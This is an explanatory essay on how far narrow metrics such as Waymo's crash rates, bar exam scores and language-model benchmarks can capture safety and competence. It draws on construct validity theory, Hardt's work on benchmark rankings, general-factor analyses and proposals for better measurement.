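# Whether narrow technical metrics can capture what matters in evaluating AI systems

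## What a metric measures and what people want to know

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems usually judge them by metrics, which are rules for turning observations of a system into numbers. A driverless taxi company publishes how far its cars travel between crashes, and a company that sells a language model publishes the model's score on a professional exam. The people who read these numbers mostly want to know something else, such as whether the car is safe or whether the model could do a lawyer's work. They can agree on the number and still disagree about that, because getting from the number to an answer takes several steps of reasoning, and any of them can fail.

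### Two running examples

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes crash rates for its fleet. Its counts include crashes in which someone was reportedly injured, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The company divides each count by its exposure, the amount of activity over which the crashes happened. Up to June 2026, that was 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) without a human driver. The resulting rate for injury crashes is 0.67 per million miles, or one in about 2.4 million kilometres. This figure means little alone, so Waymo compares it with a human baseline, the crash rate of human drivers, which it puts at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one in about 430,000 kilometres.

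The comparison depends on many judgements. Waymo built the baseline from police records in the same cities, excluded freeways, adjusted for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are never reported to police, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also excluded crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records do not list untouched vehicles either. These choices are defensible, but different ones can produce a different number. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, found 68% fewer crashes in its own comparison over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

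The other example is the American bar exam, which most law graduates must pass to practise. The count is the number of correct answers, or of points that graders award, and the closest equivalent to exposure is the number of questions. *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026), a press release from Descrybe, which sells a rival product, reports that three leading general-purpose models each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 questions. An evaluator can compare a model's score with the pass mark or with the scores of human candidates. Results are often given as a percentile, the share of human candidates whom the model outscored. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) cites a result near the 90th percentile.

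A percentile depends on who else took the exam. On the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, the national mean was 131.2 in February 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* (2026), and 140.7 in July, according to TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* (2026). A score of 136 would have been above the mean in February but below it in July.

### From observations to a verdict

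Safety and legal competence are constructs, qualities that people can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can. The term comes from psychology, where *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) used it for an attribute that psychologists assume people have and expect to see reflected in their test performance. Evaluators now apply it to machines too. Measuring a construct first requires operationalising it, which means choosing the tasks, counts and scoring rules that will stand in for it. This often relies on a proxy, a quantity measured in place of one that is harder to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, which works tolerably for most people but badly for an artist with a large fortune and small earnings.

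Suppose a language model answers 180 of 200 bar exam questions correctly. Someone chose the questions, how to present them to the model, and how to mark the answers, and the score of 90% depends on those choices. The questions are a sample of all those that could have tested the same knowledge. If the sample is unrepresentative, the score is misleading before anyone interprets it.

A system's score on a test may not show how it performs on other tasks or in other conditions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) and found that 12.3% took their items solely from conveniently available datasets. It gives the example of AIME, a mathematics contest taken without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to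 how it handles larger numbers. The form of the questions also matters. Researchers working on the Japanese bar exam had split its multi-part questions into separate true-or-false judgements until Shin (2026), in *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, tested a model on the exam in its original form. For self-driving cars, results vary by location. The insurance institute found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

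Even with a good sample, a score of 90% describes performance on bar exam questions. Reading it as a degree of legal competence is a further inference, which may be wrong if the score tracks the wrong construct. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes two ways this can happen. A test may be too narrow and miss important parts of the construct, as a multiple-choice exam misses the ability to interview a client. A test may also measure something extraneous. In Messick's example, some readers already know the subject of a passage in a reading test well, so their scores are too high for reasons unrelated to reading skill. A language model's score can be inflated in much the same way if its training data included the exam questions.

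Measuring the wrong construct can harm people. In American health care, software that selects patients for extra help has often used their predicted future costs as a proxy for their needs. Jacobs and Wallach recount a study of one such system by Obermeyer and colleagues, which found that only 18% of the patients selected were Black, because Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs than white patients who were just as ill. Even perfectly accurate predictions of cost would have sent help to the wrong people.

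The last step is to move from the construct to a judgement of success, which requires someone to decide how much competence is enough, and for what. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues write in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) that evaluators judge their results against a "normative baseline", an idea of what would be good, fair or safe enough. For the bar exam, this baseline is an official passing score. *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026), a table from NCBE, the body that writes the exam, lists the score for each jurisdiction. Where those scores differ, the same performance can earn a licence in one state but not in another.

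People often disagree about what a concept means, as well as where to draw the line, partly because they hold different values. Success is one such contested concept. Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, says there are "valid questions" about whether robots will leave people jobless, but sets them aside before discussing the company's safety record. A reader who cares most about jobs could accept every crash figure and still not call the robotaxi a success. Fairness is also contested. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over mathematical definitions of fairness are really about values, and that people should conduct them openly as such, because those most affected by a system may be unable to join an argument about formulas.

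Evaluations also rely on contested ideas well before the final verdict. Bean and colleagues judged that, among the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) propose that evaluators write out an explicit definition before they build a test, so that people can debate the concept separately from the test. Their example is a measure of text that demeans social groups. Researchers first decide which groups and which patterns of language count, such as comparing people to animals, and only then recruit annotators and write scoring rules. A disabled person can then object that the list leaves out a pattern, such as calling disabled people "inspirational", without needing to know the scoring rules.

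Rewards can distort all of these steps. When sales or careers depend on a score, developers have a reason to pick a flattering sample, to train for the test at the expense of the quality it is meant to measure, and to present the score as success itself. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value once rewards depend on it. Treating the score and the quality as the same thing makes the damage harder to notice. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) warn that evaluators who confuse a criterion with its metric risk losing the ability to ask whether the metric is appropriate. The same confusion is fairly common in public discussion. For example, the Cyprus Mail headline *Bar exam score shows AI can keep up with 'human lawyers'* moves directly from an exam score to a claim about legal ability.

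### Evidence for reading a score in a certain way

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. Cronbach and Meehl used an imaginary test, X, to show why establishing it takes special work. Scores on X have a correlation of 0.50 (where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one) with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but someone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety must also address rival interpretations, such as that X measures academic ambition. Evidence that X also correlates with other students' ratings of how tense a person is, and is almost unrelated to social class or career aims, would support the anxiety interpretation.

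Forty years later Messick concluded that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. On that view, nobody can certify the bar exam as valid once and for all. A score that is good evidence about a law graduate may be weak evidence about a language model, because the graduate probably acquired other skills while learning the answers and the model may not have.

The evidence comes in several kinds. One kind concerns content validity, which is whether the tasks cover the work in question. For example, NCBE (2026) defends its new bar exam by arguing that it better measures applied legal skills.

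Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome that people care about. In *LegalScope* (2026), a study of legal reasoning in language models, average exam scores correlated at 0.817 with average scores on real Chinese cases, though some models ranked differently on the two. Cronbach and Meehl would call this concurrent validity if the two sets of scores date from about the same time. A law firm would want to know how well the model will do on future work.

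Convergent validity is agreement between different ways of measuring the same quality. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, insisted that the methods be as independent as possible. Waymo and the insurance institute both found fewer crashes than among human drivers. This is convergent evidence, but it is weaker to the extent that both relied on the same crash reports. Jacobs and Wallach describe how agreement can mislead. COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that American defendants will reoffend, treats a new arrest as evidence of a new crime. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also count arrests, but that would not be evidence about crimes that never led to an arrest, or about arrests of innocent people.

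Discriminant validity requires that a score not correlate too strongly with something it is supposed to differ from. Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a failure is a test of social intelligence. Three of its parts correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching parts of a test of mental alertness, so there was little reason to believe that the test measured a separate quality. Wallach and colleagues cite a similar problem in AI, where some mathematics scores rise and fall with how often particular numbers occur in a system's training data, which should be irrelevant to mathematical reasoning.

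Messick asked for a convincing argument from whatever evidence is available, not for every kind of evidence in every case. He counted the social consequences of using a score as part of that evidence. He also held that judgements of validity are value judgements, so evaluators cannot postpone the dispute about success until they have finished measuring.

Cronbach and Meehl used the thermometer to show that a measure can come to deserve more trust than the judgement first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold to the touch. The readings then proved more regular than touch, physicists developed a theory of heat that explained them, and people now trust a thermometer over their own senses. It is not obvious that measures of safety or legal competence will develop in the same way, but nothing in Cronbach and Meehl's theory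 rules it out.

### What "narrow" can mean

Critics who call a metric narrow may mean different things. The metric may cover few tasks, as when 200 multiple-choice questions are used to measure ability across all legal work. Or it may combine several qualities into one number. Messick notes that a total score on an algebra test lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another. A pooled crash rate similarly lets a strong result on one type of crash offset a weaker result on another. Waymo's airbag crashes at intersections were 95% below the human baseline, but its rear-end airbag crashes were only 41% below.

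Weidinger and colleagues address a different kind of narrowness, in which evaluators test a system's technical behaviour but not its effects on people. They distinguish three layers of evaluation, using misinformation as their example. Evaluators can test how often a system produces false statements (capability), whether people who use it come to believe them (human interaction), and whether public trust in shared sources of information suffers (systemic impact). Evaluators cannot tell from a low rate of false statements how many people the remaining ones will deceive, because that depends on who uses the system and how.

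A metric can be narrow in one of these ways and not in another. The rate of injury crashes has a single dimension, but it counts harm to real people on the street. A legal exam with 10,000 questions would cover far more of the law than one with 200, but it still wouldn't involve clients. So fixing one kind of narrowness, for example by adding tasks, may not fix the others.

Some people find narrow metrics good enough because they think a well-chosen number, despite its gaps, tracks what matters closely enough to support most decisions. Others want to repair the metrics. They attribute the gaps to poor samples, vague definitions and missing evidence of validity, which they think better measurement can fix. A more sceptical view is that even the best technical metrics will miss some of what matters, especially contested values and effects on people that depend on circumstances.

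## The case that narrow metrics are good enough

Defenders of narrow metrics mostly argue that the alternatives are worse, and few claim that a number captures everything that matters. A company that calls its system "safe" or "capable" in general terms makes a claim that outsiders can't test, and if the system disappoints, the company can say it meant something else. This is harder once the company has published a number and the rule for computing it.

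### Numbers that outsiders can check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety was able to check Waymo's crash record independently, and its comparison showed a smaller advantage over human drivers than Waymo had reported. Readers can examine the baselines and mileage to see why the figures differ, so this disagreement is easier to resolve than one about whether the cars feel safe.

Public tests can also produce results that researchers would rather not see. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech recognition benchmark run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. The most advanced AI systems did no better than statistical methods considered "dumb", and the result contributed to a long drought in funding. A developer who chooses the examples for a demonstration can usually avoid showing such results.

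A threshold fixed in advance has a similar effect on researchers. Before analysing a large set of benchmark scores, Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, predicted that an adjustment would lower one statistic by at least 15 percentage points. The statistic fell by 14.9 points, and Zhu reported the prediction as failed.

An obvious weakness of this argument is that companies choose what to publish. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that Google announced its Gemini 3 model with a table in which it led on nineteen benchmarks. An outsider could check all nineteen scores without learning which other tests the company had run. Publishing a number also doesn't make it the right one to use. Defenders can reply that critics at least have something definite to dispute, and can compute a different figure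 if they think the published one is misleading.

### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, makes a more ambitious case. His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) starts from critics' charges that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do. In an essay about the book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he adds ethical objections, including the treatment of the workers who label the data. He accepts all these criticisms ("All of this is true") but wants to explain why benchmarks worked anyway.

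Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". By the standards of statistics, they should not have worked. Researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, build models on the first however they like, and rank the models by their scores on the second. The test gives a trustworthy estimate only if developers don't use its results to guide their choices, so statisticians advised locking the test set away. Machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet and competed on them for years. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes.

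His main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 a neural network beat the other methods at classifying them by a wide margin, which set off the boom in deep learning. Researchers then used the same benchmark to improve their networks for most of a decade. Another example is protein folding, where biologists accepted that the AlphaFold system had largely solved structure prediction after it did well in a blind competition. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how benchmarks grew from a tool for funding decisions into the main way researchers justify a new method.

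Hardt concedes that this is hindsight. The field advanced while it used benchmarks, but nobody can test how it would have done in the 2010s without them. So his case relies on a narrower, testable claim that the ranking of models carries over from one dataset to another even though their scores do not.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) had already provided some evidence for this by testing existing models on newly collected images of the same kinds of objects. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a much more drastic change in *ImageNot*, building a dataset the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but as different as they could make it in other respects. People had checked ImageNet's labels by hand. For ImageNot, software matched web images to classes by their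 captions, and nobody corrected the mistakes. ImageNet has 147 categories of dog, while ImageNot's classes are arbitrary nouns that ImageNet lacks.

Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine network designs, from AlexNet, the winner in 2012, to much more recent ones, and trained each from scratch on the new images. They knew which order would suit their hypothesis, so they fixed the same limited tuning budget for every design in advance. The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their proportional improvements over AlexNet were also almost the same on both datasets, with a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.01, where a slope of 1 means equal gains. Accuracy itself was much lower on ImageNot, ranging from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet.

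This is strong evidence that researchers competing on ImageNet were finding ideas that would have won elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about a finished product, because Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every design on the new data, and someone who buys a model may not. They also warn against extending the result to benchmarks as measures of what a model can do.

The two sets of scores show the main limit of rankings, which is that the top-ranked design may still not be good enough. If a buyer needs software that is right 80% of the time, the best design on ImageNet qualifies but none does on ImageNot, even though the order is identical. Defenders can answer that many decisions need only the order. A researcher choosing which design to build on only needs to know which is better, as does a company that will buy one of two products anyway.

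They could also include the existing alternative in the ranking, as Waymo does when it compares its cars with the human drivers they would replace. For language models, however, whether people or machines rank higher depends heavily on the test. Most people do nearly perfectly on some abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models show the opposite pattern. Hardt himself thinks test scores are most misleading when people use them to compare humans with machines.

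### Rankings of language models

Rankings of language models have been less stable than those of image classifiers. Hardt attributes much of this to differences in preparation. The older image classifiers all trained on the same data, but each language model trains on its developer's own selection from the internet, which may include a lot of material similar to a given test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may look better than another only because its developers trained it more on the kind of task in the test. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed harder.

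His group's remedy is to train every model on the same practice material for a benchmark before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, which required 1,464 separately trained versions. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

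Without the extra training, the average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52. Ignoring ties, this means they ranked two models in the same order about 76% of the time. With the training, average tau rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs of models, and tau increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The increase was especially large for mathematics. Tau between two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55, no higher than for many unrelated benchmarks, to 0.84.

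Perplexity, an even narrower measure, did almost as well. It measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of a text, without using any questions or tasks. Zhang and colleagues computed it on recent text from Wikipedia and two other sites. For models that developers had not yet trained to follow instructions, the ranking by perplexity agreed with the later benchmark rankings at an average tau of 0.78. For models with that training, the figure was only 0.51, so the result is of little use for comparing finished chatbots.

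The same is true, to a lesser extent, of the whole method. It ranks models by what they could do after preparation, and Zhang and colleagues accept that someone who wants to use a model as it comes should test it that way. They could not include models whose owners don't allow such training, and their 61 models were small by current standards, with no more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) each. Many benchmarks lack practice material, but *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that a form of preparation that doesn't need it also brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together.

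Hardt argues that a ranking based on many different tasks can be less dependable than one based on a single task. Combining several rankings is like combining votes in an election, and no voting system is free of odd results. The more diverse the tasks, the more the combined ranking depends on irrelevant details. Adding a few weak models to a popular collection of benchmarks can change the order of the models at the top. This gives defenders of narrow metrics a reply to critics who simply ask for more tasks, but it also means that the stability of the ImageNet years does not extend to today's broad leaderboards. On language models, Hardt leans toward repairing benchmarks rather than accepting the current numbers, and Quanta describes him as believing that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

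### Whether one test can stand for many

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explains this. AI models show the same pattern, often more strongly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

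If a single quantity explains most benchmark scores, a narrow test that tracks it well is also evidence about abilities the test does not cover. Epoch AI relies on this idea for its Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on more than one, then places all the models on a common scale. A curve fitted to past results converts a model's index value into an expected score on each benchmark, including benchmarks the model has not been tested on.

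Researchers use factor analysis to estimate how many underlying factors they need to explain a set of scores. For AI benchmarks, one factor usually explains most of the variation. It explains almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models and ten benchmarks. Even on creative tasks, one factor explained 81.5% of the variation in *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tested 83 models in six domains. Epoch AI got a lower figure, about half, from a larger and patchier collection of benchmarks. These percentages depend on the method and the choice of tests, so the differences between them don't mean much. For comparison, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40% to 60% as typical for people.

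These correlations are high enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but they are less useful than they look for choosing between two strong models, which is the choice buyers face more often. A rank correlation of 0.73 means that a model's rank on one benchmark accounts for about half of the variation in its rank on another (0.73 squared is 0.53).

Part of the correlation also comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks has results for models from 2019 to 2025, and that models so far apart in time will rank in the same order on almost any test. Two of the analyses tried to remove this effect. In Zhu's data, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and for about 60% after adjusting for release date. Krakauer's figure fell from 90% to 77%, though only 19 models had complete scores. Release date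 therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the common factor, but the factor may still mostly reflect model size. Zhu cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac in which the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters.

If larger models are better at nearly everything, then a test that detects the effects of size will predict performance on nearly everything, and a buyer does not need to know why. This seems right as long as the cause keeps operating in the same way. But the common factor in test scores has more than one possible explanation, and these explanations have different implications for tasks that nobody has tested.

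Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In what it calls the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world a high score on the usual tests would be weak evidence about a task that developers had neglected. Epoch AI finds a hint of the contingent world in a small second factor in the scores, which it calls "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that score high on this factor are good at multi-step computer tasks and less impressive at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches what Anthropic was known to be working on.

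Zhu also looked at four benchmarks meant to stand in for paid professional work, which matters more to buyers. These benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, which supports the view that a general score already covers them. But when Zhu used the other benchmarks to predict each of the four, three factors worked slightly better than one, so a single number does lose some information here. The loss was about 0.04 in squared error on scores with a variance of 1, and it disappeared with a different family of statistical models.

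The common factor also seems to be weakening as developers specialise. Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The second figure rests on four models, so it is weak evidence so far. More basically, all of these studies correlate tests with other tests, so they can't establish that the common factor extends to qualities that no benchmark measures, such as whether a model gives sensible advice to a frightened client.

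### Formulas and experts

Expert judgment is a common alternative to metrics, but it has not done well when psychologists have compared it with formulas. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty such comparisons. Each tested whether professionals' judgment or a formula combining a few recorded facts better predicted outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. The formula did about as well as the professionals or better in all but one.

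The formulas need not be sophisticated. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings that teachers gave the same students a few years later. Dawes then added up three standardised measures (a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college), weighting them equally instead of fitting the weights to the data, and the correlation was 0.48.

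*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, with the rest roughly tied. Experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview, which is a problem for the view that a good conversation with an AI system reveals more than its scores.

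Dawes thought that people are good at knowing which facts matter but bad at combining them consistently. In one study he recounts, doctors examined tissue from patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the same doctors had recorded did. On this view, experts should help choose what goes into a metric, and a formula should combine those inputs. Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. In practice, however, experts tend to see such exceptions too often.

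The psychological evidence shows that a simple metric can beat an expert, but it is no reason to assume that a particular AI benchmark would. In all of these studies, the researchers could compare the expert's and the formula's predictions with an outcome they had agreed to treat as the right answer. There is no such outcome for whether robotaxis are a success, so we can't test whether a formula judges that more accurately than an expert. Even an agreed outcome can be a bad one, as costs were for the health care software. And most benchmark scores are not formulas in Meehl's sense, because nobody has checked them against later results as he checked his.

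Defenders can partly answer this by pointing out that where there is no agreed outcome, the expert's judgement is unverified too, and the metric is at least applied in the same way to every system. In other cases, the outcome is hardly in dispute. An injury in a crash is a harm in itself, while an exam score is a sign of some hidden quality, so a count of injuries needs less interpretation.

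## The case that better measurement can repair them

People who want to repair AI metrics agree that many current scores mean little, but they blame careless measurement. Wallach and colleagues point out that social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring abstract, disputed concepts such as ideology and democracy, and have developed ways to check whether the results mean anything. AI researchers have mostly not used these methods. Wallach and colleagues often hear that current tests "kind of work", and reply that this is no longer enough when people use the systems in so many real settings. For example, a hospital may learn that models rank in the same order on different datasets and still not know what any of the scores mean for its patients.

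### From a concept to a score

Wallach and colleagues adapt a procedure from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. It starts with the background concept, the full range of meanings people give a word. Evaluators narrow this to a systematised concept, an explicit definition tied to things they can observe. They then build an instrument, which includes the questions, the guidelines for graders and the scoring rules, and use it to produce scores. They look for problems at every stage and often have to go back to an earlier one.

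Suppose a health service wants to know whether a chatbot gives helpful medical advice. Patients may call advice helpful because they understood it or because it calmed them. Doctors may mean that it was correct and sent the right people to hospital, and the finance department may care mostly about avoiding unnecessary appointments. All these meanings are part of the background concept, which is too broad to measure at once.

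The service could define advice as helpful if an adult with a new symptom and no medical training learns from it how soon to see a doctor and what to do until then. This definition leaves out chronic illness and reassurance, and patients' groups can object to that before anyone writes a test. The service also needs indicators, which are observable variables that capture the definition. It might use three: whether the patient's idea of the urgency matches that of a panel of doctors, whether the advice includes the necessary warnings, and whether the patient can repeat the instructions correctly. Adding these up would let clear instructions compensate for a missed heart attack, so the service might count a conversation as a success only if it passes on all three.

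To build its instrument, the service writes 500 cases, recruits lay people to play the patients, and has doctors grade the conversations. It could instead have used medical students as graders, who would cost less than specialists, or a language model, which would cost even less. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines language models used as graders, applying the same kinds of validity that Jacobs and Wallach apply to other measures.

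If the chatbot succeeds in 410 of the 500 cases, its score is 82%. If the cases came from textbooks, where symptoms tend to be clear, the chatbot may do worse with real patients, who often describe their symptoms vaguely or leave out something important.

Before using the score, the service should check that the score is reliable, meaning that repeated measurements agree. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a statistical model of "teacher effectiveness". If the chatbot's score changed that much from one panel of doctors to another, the service would learn little about the chatbot from it.

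Validity checks can begin before there are any scores. A nurse who reads the definition may notice that it ignores people asking on behalf of a child, which would be a failure of face validity (whether a measure looks reasonable). Once there are scores, the service can check that they agree with an independent review by pharmacists and don't simply rise with the length of the answers. It can test hypothesis validity by checking whether the scores fit what people already know, for instance that advice on common illnesses is better than advice on rare ones. To test predictive validity, it would have to follow real patients and see whether those who got high-scoring advice sought care in time. The last check is on the consequences of using the scores. If the service closed its telephone line because of the good score, people who struggle to describe symptoms in writing would be worse off, and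 Jacobs and Wallach would count that against using the score that way.

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to a test for it, without first defining the concept precisely. Two popular tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, defined a stereotype only in general terms and relied on crowdworkers, who had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts. Measures of how much training data a model repeats word for word have similar gaps. Someone has to decide how long a passage must be to count and whether a translation counts, and the answers matter in copyright disputes.

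### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how far AI research falls short of this standard. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then removed off-topic papers, such as those about a model's speed, which left 522. Its choices mostly matched people's on a sample of 50 papers, but it may have removed some relevant ones. Finally, 29 experts reviewed the remaining papers and kept 445.

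One expert per paper answered questions about the benchmark's definition, tasks, scoring and claims. A second expert did the same for 46 of the papers, and the two experts' agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. This is only moderate, so the review's percentages are rough. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies release without presenting them at a conference.

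About 22% of the papers did not define what they were measuring, and others used contested definitions. Only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that the reviewers thought was widely agreed on. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Only 16.0% of the papers reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters because on a test of 200 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, so a lead of two or three points may well be luck. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, but the reviewers accepted weak evidence, such as authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users want.

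Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems written in words.

| Recommendation | Bean and colleagues on GSM8K |
| --- | --- |
| Define the quality being measured | Clear, but the problems need both reading comprehension and reasoning, and nobody has separated the two |
| Measure only that quality | The creators gave their own model a calculator, but did not make this part of the test |
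| Choose representative tasks | The problems are varied, but rewordings of the same problem would help |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Not a problem, since the creators collected new questions |
| Prepare for leaks into training data | It needs a secret set of questions, as models do worse on new problems of the same kind |
| Compare models statistically | Good: a large sample, with results over several runs |
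| Analyse the errors | The creators did not do this, though later researchers did |
| Justify the test's validity | The creators explain how it improves on older tests, but not how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general |

The review concludes that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, and that problems arise when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. Its recommendations seem sensible, and most are cheap compared with developing a model. But the review did not test whether following them makes a benchmark better at predicting anything.

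### Rating what each task demands

Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much reading and how much reasoning each GSM8K problem requires. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in a similar way.

Eleven of the 18 scales are for general abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. On each scale, a question gets a level from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, according to a written rubric with examples. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, assigned almost 290,000 levels. Five people also rated a sample and then settled on common ratings. GPT-4o's levels matched these about as closely as the five people's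 initial ratings had matched one another (0.86 and 0.83 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good).

Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models and estimated each model's ability on each scale. To estimate knowledge of natural science, for example, they took the questions at each level of that scale whose other demands were no higher, so that failures would be more likely to reflect a lack of scientific knowledge. The share of correct answers falls as the level rises, roughly along an S-shaped curve:

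P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(a(d − θ)))

Here d is the level of demand, a is the steepness of the curve, and θ is the model's ability, the level at which it gets half the questions right. (In practice they used the area under the curve, which usually gives the same value.)

In a preprint of the same paper, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the example of Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, which answered 62% of the relevant science questions correctly and had an ability score of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would bring the percentage below 40. The ability score would still be 4.3, because it depends on the success rate at each difficulty level, not on the number of questions.

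The scales can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter version of the DeepSeek-R1 model scored 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both are meant to test mathematical reasoning. On the quantitative reasoning scale, the model's ability was 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem is at level 2, while OlymMATH Hard problems are around level 4 and sometimes 5.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the 20 benchmarks measure what their creators claim. They required a wide range of demands on the intended abilities (an average level of at least 2, with a standard deviation of at least 1) and an average below 2 on all other abilities. No benchmark did well on both requirements. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, met the first only for attention, the ability to find the relevant details in a text. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, and a benchmark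 can miss one narrowly, but they are unlikely to explain a failure like MedCalcBench's.

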